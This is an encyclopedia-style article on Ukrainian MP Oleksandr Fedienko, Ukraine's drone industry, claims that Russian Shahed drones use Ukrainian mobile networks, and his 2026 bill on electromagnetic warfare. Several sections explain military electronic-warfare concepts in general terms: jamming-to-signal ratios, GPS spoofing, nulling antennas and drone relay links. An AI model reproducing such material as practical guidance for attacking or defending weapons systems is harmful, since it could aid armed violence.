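# Oleksandr Fedienko on drone warfare and Ukraine's drone industry

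## Fedienko's role and the growth of drone warfare, 2022 to 2024

Oleksandr Fedienko is a Ukrainian member of parliament for Servant of the People, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's party. He sits on the parliamentary committee on national security, defence and intelligence and chairs its subcommittee on cyberspace and government communications. English-language sources also spell his name Fediienko, Fediyenko and Fediienco. He worked in the internet business before entering politics, and most of his public statements about the war concern who controls networks, who attacks them and what travels over them. Drones are part of this subject because nearly all of them depend on radio signals.

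Drones now do much of the killing in the war that Russia widened into a full-scale invasion in February 2022. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister whose earlier ministry had helped to launch Ukraine's main drone programme, said drones made 95% of battlefield strikes. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) attributes 60% of Russian losses to FPV drones alone. These are small, cheap drones that a pilot flies using a live video feed from the drone's camera, often crashing them into the target. Strikes and losses are different measures, and both figures come from officials with a stake in the drone effort, so they are a better guide to scale than to exact proportions.

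### From internet providers to the security committee

The fullest account of Fedienko's early career is his own, in a message he sent on 1 November 2022 to a mailing list of the RIPE NCC, the Amsterdam organisation that allocates internet addresses in Europe, the Middle East and Central Asia. In *Regarding information manipulation, regarding the situation with the transfer of IP addresses*, Fedienko (2022) wrote that he had started at an internet company around 1993, had built many such companies himself and held four degrees. He added that the Internet Association of Ukraine, a trade body, had elected him five years in a row and that he had become chairman of its board. *Weaponization of stolen IP addresses*, an article by the state news agency Ukrinform, confirms that he once headed the association and that he belongs to the Servant of the People faction, but the only source for the companies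 and degrees is Fedienko himself.

Fedienko spent his first three years in parliament, from 2019, on the committee for digital transformation. The committee's chairman thanked him and two other departing members for their work on 12 October 2022, according to the parliamentary transcript of the meeting, *Стенограма засідання Комітету з питань цифрової трансформації* (Verkhovna Rada, 2022). Fedienko had joined the national security committee by 11 October, when he sent a letter from that committee that Holen (2022) answered in *RIPE NCC Response to Committee of the Verkhovna Rada of Ukraine*.

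The start of his chairmanship is harder to date. On 5 February 2024, parliament's press service called him only a member of the committee, in the Verkhovna Rada's *Oleksandr Fediienko* (2024). On 16 September 2024, Media Center Ukraine's *Fediienko warns fewer telecom operators could threaten information access in Ukraine* (2024) introduced him as head of the cybersecurity subcommittee. He may already have held that post in February, since a chairman is also a member. An undated author profile on the news site Liga.net, *Oleksandr Fediienco*, lists both posts.

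Companies in occupied parts of Ukraine were losing control of their blocks of IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet, and the blocks were turning up under other owners. In his mailing-list message of 1 November, Fedienko called for the registry to stop all such transfers across Ukraine, because missiles were hitting the whole country and he thought an attack from Belarus was possible. He had already raised the problem in his letter of 11 October. Holen, the registry's managing director, replied on 20 October that he shared the aim of protecting Ukrainian holders but had to stay within the registry's policies, and he invited Fedienko to take part in meetings on the subject on 26 October. In the Ukrinform article, Fedienko compared a stolen address to a car with Ukrainian number plates and a Russian driver, and said that people remember the plates after the explosion.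 Russian drones that connect to Ukrainian mobile networks, which he discussed in 2025, pose much the same problem.

His other statements from these years cover similar subjects. In February 2024 he described cyberspace as a front without a visible line of contact, and as a race between people who invent attacks and people who learn to stop them. That September he argued that Ukraine's unusually large number of internet providers had kept people connected through the war, and that proposed rules for telecom operators put this at risk. Ukrinform's *MP* reports a later comment on a bill to create cyber forces, in which he argued that Ukraine must develop cyber capability because it has no nuclear deterrent. He correctly noted that NATO recognised cyberspace as a domain of warfare in 2016, but the report's parallel with nuclear weapons goes well beyond what NATO did.

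### What a drone needs from the radio spectrum

Different kinds of drone have quite different weaknesses. The table describes typical designs for the four kinds that matter here, but individual models vary.

| Kind | Task | How it finds its way | What jamming attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance drone | Watches enemy positions and helps artillery to aim | An operator steers by radio, usually with satellite navigation | The video feed, the commands and the drone's knowledge of its position |
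| FPV drone | Hits vehicles, positions and soldiers near the front | A pilot steers by radio and camera, often to the moment of impact | The commands and the video feed |
| Long-range strike drone | Hits fixed targets far behind the front | It follows a programmed route by satellite navigation and motion sensors | Satellite navigation |
| Interceptor drone | Destroys other drones in the air | An operator steers by radio and camera, sometimes with help from radar | The commands and the video feed |

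Of all long-range drones, Ukrainians know the Shahed best. It is a one-way attack drone of Iranian design that Russia builds and launches at Ukrainian cities. Interceptors are the most recently developed defence against it. Rushton (2026), in *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*, describes how faster, jet-powered Shaheds led Ukraine to look for new interceptors. In the first two years of the full-scale war, reconnaissance drones and then FPV drones dominated the discussion. Morenets (2023), in *Inside Ukraine’s drone army*, reported from Kyiv during that summer's counter-offensive that troops clearing miles of landmines needed drones to fly ahead and look for the enemy. She wrote that Russia had many more drones and was adept at jamming Ukraine's.

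Electronic warfare means jamming, deceiving or detecting an enemy's radio signals, and protecting one's own. A jammer does its work at a receiver, by drowning the signal that the receiver is listening for. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so for two transmitters on the same frequency, with similar antennas and a clear line of sight to the drone, the ratio of jamming to command signal is roughly

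J/S = (P_j / P_c) × (d_c / d_j)²

where P_j and P_c are the power of the jammer and of the pilot's transmitter, and d_j and d_c are their distances from the drone. Take a pilot 5 kilometres away and a jammer of equal power 100 metres away. The jamming arrives 50² = 2,500 times stronger than the commands. Move the jammer back to 5 kilometres and the two signals are equal. This is why a modest device on a vehicle can protect that vehicle in the last seconds of an attack and do little for a trench a few kilometres off. Pilots respond by changing frequency, raising power or placing a relay closer to the target. A fibre-optic drone avoids the contest altogether, because its commands travel through a thin cable that it unwinds in flight.

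The drone sends its video feed to the pilot, so a jammer has to reach the receiver on the pilot's side to block it. An FPV attack can therefore fail because the drone stops receiving commands or because the pilot loses the video.

A basic Shahed has no pilot whose signal can be jammed, so defenders target its satellite navigation instead. The drone relies on signals from satellites some 20,000 kilometres away, which are extremely faint when they arrive. A ground transmitter can overpower these signals, or imitate them to feed the drone a false position, a technique called spoofing. The drone's motion sensors still work without satellites, but their errors build up and the drone drifts off course. Russia has responded with antennas that reduce reception from the direction of a jammer. Ukrinform's *Ukraine actively developing anti-drone tech* warns that this defence may also disrupt satellite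 navigation in civilians' mobile phones during air raid alerts.

### The Army of Drones

In July 2022, Ukraine's General Staff and the Ministry of Digital Transformation, which Fedorov then ran, launched the Army of Drones, a state programme to buy and repair drones and train their operators. In its first year, the programme worked alongside public fundraising, some of it for very small batches. In March 2023, the government's donation platform, UNITED24, asked an online community of Ukraine's supporters to pay for 240 Ukrainian-made FPV drones, 20 for each month of the invasion, in *NAFO Fleet, Part 2* (2023). The drones cost $700 each, or $168,000 in total.

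Maksym Muzyka, whose company makes an attack drone called the Punisher, told NPR (Myre, 2023) that military demand far exceeded Ukrainian manufacturing capacity and that his company was fully booked through the end of the year. The army was buying dozens of models from different makers, which Muzyka called "a nightmare" for logistics, training and repair. He still thought the result was worthwhile because drones were doing dangerous scouting that soldiers used to do on foot.

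The total for 2023 was far larger. Fedorov wrote in a newspaper column that the programme had contracted more than 300,000 drones that year, 90% of them Ukrainian-made, according to Ukrinform's *More than 300 thousand UAVs contracted last year under 'Army of Drones'*. FPV drones grew fastest, from 500 in 2022 to about 100,000 in 2023. These figures are mostly for contracted drones, which may reach the front months later or not at all. Ukrainian-made drones may also contain many foreign parts.

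Fedorov gave the state's drone budget for 2023 as 40 billion hryvnias, and Ukrinform's *Ukraine mulls “E-warfare Army”, “Army of Robots” following “Army of Drones” success* repeats the sum in hryvnias. One early report put the programme's spending in dollars, which cannot be right, because $40 billion would have meant more than $130,000 for each of the 300,000 drones. At the 2023 official rate of about 36.6 hryvnias to the dollar, the budget was worth roughly $1.1 billion, or at most about $3,600 per drone. That is a believable average for a mixture of $700 FPV drones and more expensive reconnaissance aircraft.

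The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine explains the sudden turn to FPV drones as a response to a shortage of artillery ammunition, and dates their appearance on the battlefield to 2023. But 500 were purchased in 2022, so the army had them earlier, and 2023 is better understood as the year they became a mass weapon. The shortage explanation is plausible, because a drone that can chase a moving vehicle can do some of what would otherwise take several shells, and small workshops can assemble it.

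At his press conference on 19 December 2023, Zelenskyy set a target of producing one million FPV drones the following year, ten times the 2023 purchases. He also called for special drone units and for simple training facilities that would be "not Soviet" (President of Ukraine, 2023). By August 2024 the defence ministry's procurement agency had contracted more than 350,000 drones of all kinds for 30 billion hryvnias, 95% of them Ukrainian-made, according to UNN's *The Ministry of Defense purchased 350 thousand drones for UAH 30 billion* (2024). The agency had ordered more drones in under eight months than the Army of Drones had in all of 2023, but its orders alone do not show whether Ukraine was on course for the million, since Zelenskyy's target was for production and other bodies were also buying drones.

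### From seven manufacturers to more than 500

By Fedorov's count, the number of Ukrainian drone makers rose from seven to more than 500. Some of that growth followed changes in the law. In February 2023 Zelenskyy signed two laws that lifted customs duties and value-added tax on imported drones, thermal imagers and night-vision devices, which helped buyers of finished equipment. Babel's *Parliament has exempted goods for the production and repair of drones* reports that parliament later extended tax relief to goods for making and repairing drones. This helped Ukrainian factories directly.

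StateWatch (2026), in a comparative analysis of drone procurement, gives most weight to a government resolution of 24 March 2023. It argues that until then Ukrainian law had not defined how companies should produce drones or how the state should buy and supply them, so makers could not easily grow, reinvest their profits or compete with foreign firms. The resolution set up a two-year experiment with its own procurement rules, and private companies used it to expand to hundreds of thousands of drones a year. The timing fits this explanation, but the 40 billion hryvnias arrived in the same year. A manufacturer with a guaranteed customer has reason to expand under almost any rules, so it is hard to say how much the resolution would have done without the money.

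Fedorov's figure also counts a workshop and a factory equally, and it is little guide to how many companies hold state contracts. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine counted more than 160 makers of FPV drones at the start of 2026. The two figures can both be right, because Fedorov's 500 includes makers of every kind of drone.

Jammer production followed a similar path about a year later. In February 2024, Fedorov announced in Kyiv Independent's *Minister* (2024) that he wanted "to replicate the success with drones" by opening electronic warfare production to competing private firms. In April the army received 2,000 short-range jammers from companies in Brave1, the government's platform for funding and testing defence technology. UNITED24's *2,000 short-range electronic warfare devices from Brave1 cluster members* (2024) describes such devices as one of the most effective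 defences against Russian FPV drones, and records that Servant of the People, Fedienko's party, gave 180 million hryvnias from its annual budget for the first batch. Nothing ties Fedienko personally to the party's decision.

The national security committee, on which Fedienko sat, had a more direct part in drone supply that spring. On 3 April 2024 the government introduced a bill to let the State Service of Special Communications and Information Protection, which secures government communications, supply the armed forces with drones and jammers. Centre UA's *Draft bill #11144 of April 3, 2024* shows that the bill went to the committee for review. Parliament passed it with 275 votes, according to Andreikovets, in *Parliament allowed the State Service of Special Communications to buy drones*. The law allows the agency to buy attack drones. It also lets the agency organize operator training and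 test drones, and all these powers apply only during martial law. Yaroslav Zheleznyak, an opposition member, described the arrangement as a stopgap until the defence ministry could take over the buying.

His view of the bill is unclear. No statement by him from 2022 to 2024 on the Army of Drones, FPV drones or Ukraine's long-range strikes has been found, although the transcripts of parliament's plenary sittings may contain one. He did mention drones in his November 2022 message to the RIPE NCC, among the weapons Russia was firing at Ukraine. He listed one day's attacks: 55 Kh-101 cruise missiles, one Kh-59 guided missile, 22 S-300 missiles, four Shaheds and one Lancet, a smaller Russian attack drone. Five of the 83 weapons were drones. He gave these figures to impress on the mailing list's readers what Ukrainians were living through, and drew no conclusion about drones from them.

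Fedienko spoke more directly about drones in March 2025, when he told a cybersecurity forum in Kyiv that modern war includes cyber operations that can affect how drones work. dev.ua's *Lawmaker Fedienko proposes outsourcing the issue of cyber defense from the state* reports this passing remark near the end. The article is about his anger at parliament, which had just failed to pass a bill on protecting state networks.

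## 2025: Shahed drones, mobile networks and air defence

In late May 2025, Fedienko wrote on Facebook that Shaheds somehow "live" inside Ukraine's mobile networks while they fly over the country. He was responding to an Economist article that reported that the newest Shaheds were guided by artificial intelligence and no longer depended on satellite navigation. Telegram bots supposedly passed their flight data and video to Russian operators. The evidence included a note that a sympathetic Russian engineer had reportedly left inside a drone. Komersant's *People's deputies against drones* (2025) covered Fedienko's post on 2 June, about a week after the first reports of it.

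### The claim about A-GPS

Fedienko wrote that a Shahed could carry a plastic SIM card, an electronic one or one that exists only as software, and that with this equipment it could already fly by assisted GPS (A-GPS), in which a mobile network sends data that helps a receiver find its position from satellites faster. He concluded that there was no longer any point in fitting drones with the expensive controlled reception pattern antennas (CRPAs) that Russia had added to its Shaheds to resist jamming.

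"I don't know if this is true or not," he wrote, according to dev.ua's *"Shaheeds" are no longer jammed by electronic warfare*. He said that if it was true, it would explain why Russian operators switched off their own networks during air alerts. He would not comment on the engineer's note, which he called a conspiracy theory.

He cited GPS spoofing around the mobile networks as a clue. During attacks, spoofing meant for drones sometimes makes Ukrainians' phones show them in another region or even another country. But false satellite signals can only mislead a drone that still uses satellite navigation, so if anything, the spoofing is evidence against his theory.

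He was more accurate about what drones send back. He saw the internet mainly as a channel for flight data, and dev.ua's *Shaheds with Ukrainian 4G cards on board fly to us* reprints a sample message he made up from "shahed 1". It reads like the automatic alert a network engineer gets when a router fails, but it also gives the drone's remaining fuel, height, speed and the coordinates where the link dropped. In early 2026, an expert quoted by dev.ua described a Shahed tracker that could transmit similar data, including the drone's location and the state of its engine.

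### What a mobile link can and cannot do

A drone can report its position over a mobile network by sending just a few numbers, which can wait until it is back in coverage. Liga.net's *Ukraine considers restricting mobile Internet in areas targeted by Russian "Shahed" drones* explains that Russian planners can still use the data after an attack to route later drones around Ukrainian air defences. The RNT Foundation's *Shahed-136 With Cellular Modem Found In Ukraine* (2023) had listed this possibility, along with changing a drone's route in flight, soon after the first such modem was found.

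Remote control is far more demanding, because the operator needs a steady connection with little delay, and usually live video. Mobile networks serve people on the ground, and a drone at 2,000 metres passes quickly from one mast's coverage area to the next.

Fedienko's argument concerned navigation, and here the details matter. A satellite receiver measures its distance from several satellites at once. For each satellite i,

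ρ_i = |x − s_i| + c·b

where ρ_i is the measured distance, x the receiver's position, s_i the satellite's position, c the speed of light and b the error of the receiver's clock. The three coordinates of x and the clock error make four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. Ordinarily it learns each s_i from the satellite's own slow broadcast, which takes around half a minute. A-GPS delivers the same information over the mobile network almost at once. The receiver must still measure every ρ_i from the satellite's signal, and if a jammer has drowned that signal, the extra data cannot replace it. A-GPS might help a drone recover sooner after it leaves a jammed area, but it does not make the drone immune to jamming.

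Unlike A-GPS, locating a device from mobile masts needs no satellites. The device or the network estimates a rough position from the masts in range and the strength or delay of their signals. The error can be a hundred metres or so in a city and several kilometres in the countryside. That would help a drone whose motion sensors had drifted, but it would seldom be accurate enough to hit a particular building. dev.ua's explanation of A-GPS conflates the two techniques, and Fedienko may have done the same. If he meant positioning from masts, he had a better case that mobile networks could help a jammed drone.

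He would still have been wrong about the antennas. A CRPA combines the signals from several small antenna elements so that whatever arrives from a jammer's direction cancels out. In theory, an antenna with N elements can cancel up to N − 1 jammers in different directions, so defenders need at least eight well-spaced jammers against an eight-element antenna. Militarnyi's *Russia Equips Shahed-136 Drones With Mobile Communication Modules* describes antennas of up to 16 elements on the Shahed, which still relied on satellite navigation. Russia is unlikely to have paid for these antennas if a SIM card could have replaced them.

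### Flash and Kovalenko disagree about remote control

The best-known reply came from Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who publishes under the name Flash. He said that nobody had found any note, and that Shaheds had no artificial intelligence and still flew by satellite navigation. Some carried a tracker with a SIM card that tried to send location, speed and altitude to a Telegram bot. Ukrainians had recovered hundreds, perhaps thousands, of these modems and SIM cards and blocked them from Ukrainian networks. He attributed the Shaheds' recent success to a change in Russian tactics and to new CRPA antennas with 8 to 12 elements, which made jamming less effective.

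Andriy Kovalenko, who heads the state's Center for Countering Disinformation, also dismissed the note. But he said that Russia had put cameras on some Shaheds and had been controlling them remotely since 2024, and that Ukraine was still shooting them down. Beskrestnov said that Shaheds had no such function.

As general statements these cannot both be right, but the two men may have been talking about different radio links. Beskrestnov was answering a story about Telegram and mobile networks. According to Komersant, he also said that a video supposedly shot from a Shahed over Sumy, near the Russian border, was sent through a radio modem with a direct link to Russia. If so, he already accepted that a Shahed could send live video without using mobile networks. In dev.ua's *Inside from a mobile operator*, an anonymous manager at a mobile operator agreed with him about those networks, saying that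 drones could not send video through them and could at most pass short messages over a service channel.

Sources agree less about whether mobile networks help the drones navigate. The SSU, Ukraine's security service, announced the arrest of two people it accused of smuggling Ukrainian SIM cards to Russia through the European Union, and said the cards improved the drones' communication and navigation. Beskrestnov accepted in June that mobile internet could help drones navigate, according to prm.ua's *The Rada Debates Limiting Mobile Phone Use Amid Shahed Drone Strikes* (2025). He had earlier said that the drones were only trying to report their location.

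### Remote control arrives by another route

By 2026 it was clear that Shaheds could be piloted remotely. In UNITED24 Media's *Five Shaheds Had One Mission*, Beskrestnov, by then a defence ministry adviser, described how Russia had sent five jet-powered Shaheds, controlled in real time, to kill him at home. Air defences shot down three and another crashed about 70 metres away, but the fifth hit his house. Investigators recovered cameras and modems from the wreckage.

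But the link no longer depended on anyone else's network. Russia used Starlink satellite terminals until SpaceX blocked the unauthorised ones in early February 2026, then turned to mesh radio (Moroziuk, 2026, *'Very difficult to defeat'*). In a mesh network, each drone or ground station passes signals on to others, so commands and video can travel much further than a single radio could send them. On 29 September, Russia released footage of a strike on a Kyiv business centre. According to Beskrestnov, a second drone had circled nearly three kilometres above the site and relayed the attacking drone's signals.

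Some of the relays stood in Belarus. *Від Білорусі до Києва* (Matusiak, 2026) reports that Ukraine publicly identified four of them in June 2026 and demanded that Belarus switch them off, and that Ukrainian border guards said in September that Belarus was helping again. In Radio Svoboda's *Залишили «шахеди» без зв'язку*, a Ukrainian drone regiment said it had reduced attacks on Zaporizhzhia by destroying mesh links. This is the regiment's own assessment, but it points to a target unrelated to civilian phones.

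On 3 December 2026 Beskrestnov again denied that Russia controlled Shaheds through Kyivstar, a large Ukrainian mobile operator. He said the drones' modems still tried to register on Ukrainian networks, but the networks refused them. *Чи справді Росія керує дронами через український мобільний зв'язок* (Skavron, 2026) reports Beskrestnov's account of failed Russian attempts to connect drones with foreign SIM cards between 2022 and 2024. These attempts may partly explain Kovalenko's claim. Within 20 to 30 kilometres of the border, drones can still send flight data through Russian and Belarusian mobile networks. According to *"Флеш" відповів на чутки про керування "Шахедами" через "Київстар"* (Rozhyk, 2026), operators and the security service check network logs for drone traffic and find none.

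Shaheds have also become less dependent on satellites, a change The Economist had reported too early. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) describes drones that compare the ground below with stored pictures. (Geran is the Russian name for the Shahed family.) *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground* (Stanovych, 2026) reports that Russia is now also studying navigation by the Earth's magnetic field. Neither method needs a SIM card. Much of this later evidence comes from Beskrestnov, now an adviser to Zelenskyy, though the recovered hardware and Russia's own footage support his account of remote control.

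### Switching off mobile data

Fedienko's practical proposals did not depend on his theory about A-GPS, because any use of the networks by drones was a reason to stop it. He blamed the operators for doing too little. He told dev.ua that his committee had met them many times a year earlier, but "they are just sabotaging" because the work meant buying equipment and analysing data. Kyivstar answered that it cooperated constantly with the security and defence forces. The anonymous manager said that the country's military leadership had been studying the problem for more than two years, and that operators could disconnect most such drones in advance with algorithms that spot unusual behaviour on the network. Fedienko did not name the companies he had in mind, so his complaint is hard to check, but the manager's account makes "sabotage" seem too strong a word for the whole industry.

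In May Fedienko expected that mobile data would eventually be cut during attacks. In June the national security committee discussed temporary shutdowns with operators, the military and intelligence agencies, according to Ukrainian News Agency's *Ukraine may start turning off mobile communications during russian shelling*. Fedienko then told the BBC that parliament would consider switching off parts of the network where Shaheds were active if the military advised it, and conceded that this might be unpopular. Fixed broadband would stay on. A working group attached to his subcommittee was drafting recommendations, most of which were to remain secret.

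A mobile internet shutdown would interrupt position reports and any control that ran through mobile data. It would be less effective against a drone that used masts as landmarks, because the masts keep transmitting unless the network operator turns them off completely. It would not affect satellite navigation, motion sensors, cameras or mesh radio. Ivan Stupak, a former security service officer, expected only partial success for this reason in prm.ua's *Disabling mobile internet during "shaheed" attacks* (2025), although he said he was relying on specialists he trusted.

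The disruption to civilians depends on how large an area loses mobile service, and for how long. A propeller-driven Shahed flies at roughly 180 kilometres an hour, so it crosses a sector 30 kilometres wide in about ten minutes. A shutdown for one drone would be a small nuisance, but an attack by hundreds over several hours could keep the same sector offline for most of the night, when people want to know where the drones are heading. Russia has already tried shutdowns on a large scale. Bob Tollast, a land warfare expert at a London think tank, called them "quite a desperate tactic" in RUSI's *Russians feel strain of Putin's war with mobile internet shutdowns* (2026). He pointed to the economic losses and noted that many Ukrainian drones have other ways to navigate.

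In October 2026 Fedienko complained that large operators were not repairing their networks in Kramatorsk, near the front, where mobile service was patchy and local internet providers were keeping people connected. Syzov (2026), in *Інтернет під обстрілами*, also reports Fedienko's advice to buy mobile and home internet from different companies.

Blocking individual SIM cards would leave most civilians connected. One proposal was to refuse cards that enter a coverage area at high speed, and almost no car or train in Ukraine reaches 180 kilometres an hour. In NV's *Ukraine considers blocking mobile networks during air raids* (2025), Fedienko's committee colleague Fedir Venislavskyi also said that operators could identify such cards. The operator's manager admitted that the method sometimes cut off real customers near the front, where losing a connection can be dangerous.

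Identifying subscribers looks like a weaker defence. More than 80% of Ukrainian mobile users were anonymous in June 2025, and about 25 million SIM cards were not tied to any document. Fedienko wanted some form of identification but opposed requiring a passport to buy a card. Beskrestnov called a passport requirement nonsense because Russia could buy cards in the names of people in occupied territory. Russian drones have also carried foreign cards, which Ukrainian identification rules would not cover. Meduza's *Lithuanian SIM cards found in Russian drones that attacked Ukraine* (2026) reports that eight prepaid cards from one Lithuanian brand were found in drones used in 2025. The operator said that customers had bought and activated them in 2024, before Lithuania made registration compulsory.

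In September 2025 the chief of the General Staff, Andriy Hnatov, said that the military planned to reduce 4G or 5G capacity locally during drone attacks rather than shut down mobile service, as Militarnyi's *Ukraine's General Staff Plans to Restrict Mobile Internet During Russian Attacks* reports. If Beskrestnov is right that the networks now reject the drones' modems, blocking their SIM cards has achieved most of what Fedienko wanted from a shutdown, with much less disruption for everyone else.

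### The warning to Poland and Romania

On 15 September 2025, after a Russian missile struck the Cabinet of Ministers building in Kyiv, Fedienko spoke to the television channel Espreso about air defence. His first concern was a strike on the parliament building. He said this could leave Ukraine unable to change its laws, because the constitution and parliament's own rules gave members no legal way to work remotely. He said many members were afraid to attend, but he considered it his duty.

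In Espreso's *Russia's attack on cabinet signals new threat to allies' capitals* (2025), Fedienko said similar strikes on government buildings in Poland or Romania were "only a matter of time". He asked partners to help strengthen Ukraine's air defence and to cooperate more closely on protecting the airspace of all the countries concerned. He did not specify which weapons he wanted or who would command a joint defence.

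Five days before the warning, 21 drones had entered Poland, according to the Polish president's office, and one house had been damaged. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, rejected criticism of the country's air defence and said that the same result in Ukraine would have counted as a success. Militarnyi's *Local SIM Cards Found in Russian Drones That Entered Poland* (2026) reports that Polish investigators later found SIM cards from Polish operators in some of the drones. The cards might suggest that Russia had planned the flight into Poland, but they do not prove it, because Polish cards can also roam on Ukrainian networks.

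A drone straying across a border is also very different from a deliberate missile strike on a NATO member's government, and Fedienko gave no evidence that Russia intended such a strike. His case for joint air defence does not depend on that intent, because drones can also enter NATO airspace by accident. In September 2026, NATO jets shot down a drone over Lithuania for the first time. Lithuanian authorities said it was a Russian drone bound for Ukraine that Ukrainian jamming had sent off course.

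## June 2026: Fedienko's bill on electromagnetic warfare

Ukraine's forces jam Russian drones every day, but the law that sets out the General Staff's powers over radio frequencies mentions only protection and monitoring. On 5 June 2026 Fedienko asked the national security committee to back bill 13140, which would add attack to those powers. He and other MPs had registered the bill on 28 March 2025. It would also extend Ukraine's military rules from radio to all electromagnetic waves, including light, and rename electronic warfare as electromagnetic warfare.

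### Fedienko's case

Fedienko told the committee that radio waves are only "a drop in the sea", according to the Verkhovna Rada transcript. He said that no basic law treated infrared, visible light, X-rays and gamma rays as a military resource of the state. He argued that Parliament had to write one because Article 92 of the constitution says that only laws can set the principles for using natural resources. He did not want to leave the matter to officials and their internal documents. He added that the Pentagon had defined the electromagnetic spectrum as a sixth domain of war from about 2020, and NATO's leadership from 2023. The other five are land, sea, air, space and cyberspace.

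He also conceded that the bill was "not directly for today" and was most likely meant for the future. Yet in an earlier written reply to parliament's legal experts, which the Verkhovna Rada published with the bill, he had called the fight against Russian drones the first use of the new rules and an extremely urgent task. When the experts suggested allowing more time before the law took effect, he replied that "war does not wait". Both descriptions can be true because the bill covers jamming, which is needed now, as well as X-rays, for which rules can wait.

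The natural-resource argument is stronger for radio than for the rest of the spectrum. The written reply cites the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, which calls radio frequencies and geostationary orbit limited natural resources, but the quoted passage does not refer to light or gamma rays. Ukraine also already regulates radio frequencies by law.

Fedienko also claimed more about NATO than his own side's papers do. In his written reply, he admits that NATO headquarters has not finished the relevant changes. Pampukha, Yatsuk, Tyshchuk and colleagues (2025) write in *Електромагнітний простір у сфері оборони* that the United States treats the spectrum as a separate domain, but NATO's documents do not. However, even the American manual quoted in the reply calls it "a maneuver space", a looser term than "domain". The bill's explanatory note counts the spectrum as the seventh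 domain because it also counts information as a domain, but the number does not affect any of the bill's provisions.

Petro Yatsuk, who co-wrote the article, belonged to the working group behind the bill and presented it to the committee with Fedienko. Fedienko stressed that scholars and parliament's research service had worked on the text. The article offers only weak independent support for the bill, though, because it takes its main definitions from the bill and cites it as their source.

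### From protection to attack

Bill 13140 would amend the laws on defence, the armed forces, national security, mobilisation and electronic communications. The Verkhovna Rada text defines electromagnetic space as the part of the physical domains and cyberspace where electromagnetic waves travel "without an artificial waveguide". It defines electromagnetic warfare as organisational and technical measures to deter or repel armed aggression in that space.

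The most important change for drone defence is to the General Staff's role. The Verkhovna Rada website's comparison of present and proposed law shows that the General Staff currently organises "radio-electronic protection" and monitors military and other special-purpose transmitters. Under the bill, it would organise electromagnetic reconnaissance, attack (including deliberate interference) and protection. Yatsuk said that without this change the forces lacked legal grounds for systematic action against an aggressor's signals.

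The written reply cites Article 19 of the constitution in his support, under which state bodies may act only within the powers the constitution and laws give them. On a strict reading, a power to protect does not include a power to attack. But the armed forces already have a duty to repel aggression, and according to the explanatory note, their directorate for electronic and cyber warfare already plans and conducts jamming. The bill would therefore mostly clarify the legal basis for existing practice. That could still matter to an officer who has to answer for using a new weapon, and the reply mentions legal protection for service members as a benefit.

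The bill also covers matters beyond the General Staff. SUD.UA's *Electronic Warfare Units Will Receive New Status and Powers* (2026) highlights a clause that would classify another state's blockade of Ukraine's electromagnetic space as an act of armed aggression. The president could order operations in that space, as he already can in cyberspace. Under martial law, the government could restrict electromagnetic devices, whoever owned them. Some civil servants who work on electromagnetic warfare would be exempt from mobilisation.

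The new clause on attack would replace the present one, which would also remove the reference to monitoring. The communications regulator supported the bill, but in its opinion to the Verkhovna Rada it proposed keeping the old clause and adding attack in a new one. Another clause would ban special-purpose radio equipment if its type is not in an official register or its technology is not in the national frequency plan. If applied strictly, this ban could hinder drone units that change frequencies to escape jamming. The defence ministry considered the ban unnecessary because existing law covers the matter.

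### Where drone signals fall

Yatsuk told the committee that the law now covers frequencies from 8 kilohertz to 3 terahertz. The bill would extend this down to zero and up to 3 × 10²⁴ hertz, far into the gamma-ray range. But the legal definition quoted in Fedienko's written reply covers radio waves below 3 terahertz and gives no lower limit, so in practice the bill would extend the range upwards.

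Most FPV drones would be unaffected by that extension. Their control links often use frequencies around 900 megahertz, and their analogue video often uses 5.8 gigahertz. Both lie well inside the present range. A fibre-optic drone sends its signals as light, commonly at a wavelength of 1,550 nanometres. Frequency is the speed of light divided by wavelength, so

f = c / λ = (2.998 × 10⁸ m/s) / (1.55 × 10⁻⁶ m) ≈ 1.93 × 10¹⁴ Hz

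This is about 193 terahertz, or 64 times the present upper limit.

| Signal | Frequency | In the present legal range? | In the bill's electromagnetic space? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV control link | About 900 MHz | Yes | Yes |
| FPV video | About 5.8 GHz | Yes | Yes |
| Main civilian GPS signal | About 1.6 GHz | Yes | Yes |
| Light inside a drone's fibre-optic cable | About 193 THz | No | No, because the cable is a waveguide |
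| Visible light reaching a drone's camera | About 430–770 THz | No | Yes |

The fourth row follows from the bill's definition of electromagnetic space, because an optical fibre is an artificial waveguide. Fedienko also says expressly in his written reply that signals in optical or copper cables are outside electromagnetic space. Yatsuk made this less clear in committee when he listed fibre-optic lines among the systems that use electromagnetic waves and said that all such waves should come under one set of rules.

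Changing the definition would not make it possible to jam the cable. Its glass core traps light by reflecting it back whenever it meets the surrounding layer at a shallow angle. Most light that enters through the side crosses the core and leaves, so it does not reach the receiver. Defenders have to cut the cable, destroy the drone or find its pilot instead.

The wider frequency range is relevant to other weapons, such as lasers that blind a drone's camera or burn the drone itself, which send light through the open air. Thermal imagers and the flares that aircraft use to decoy heat-seeking missiles also work at frequencies above the radio range. Microwave weapons that damage electronics usually work at a few gigahertz, which the law already covers. Against a radio-controlled FPV drone, a wider range alone adds nothing, so the useful part of the bill is the explicit power to attack.

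### Definitions, permits and borders

The General Staff's representative supported a first reading on condition that the authors took account of comments it had sent on 15 April 2025. When committee member Iryna Friz asked what those comments were, he named the definitions of electromagnetic space and electromagnetic warfare, and permits to import radio equipment.

In proposals published by the Verkhovna Rada, the armed forces' electronic warfare directorate wanted the definition of electromagnetic warfare to include offensive action and directed-energy weapons. This would suit the bill's purpose better than Fedienko's wording, which covers only measures to deter or repel aggression. The directorate also described electromagnetic space as a physical environment made up of fields and emissions. The digital ministry (Мінцифри) warned that Fedienko's version could create legal uncertainty because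 it treated "space" and "spectrum" as the same thing, and pointed out that Ukrainian law does not define an electromagnetic wave.

The permit rules affect manufacturers more directly. The General Staff can now issue import permits for military radio equipment only to "special users", mainly the forces and other state bodies. The directorate wanted companies that import equipment for these users to qualify too, to encourage development and production. A firm building jammers for the army could then apply in its own name to import the transmitters it needed.

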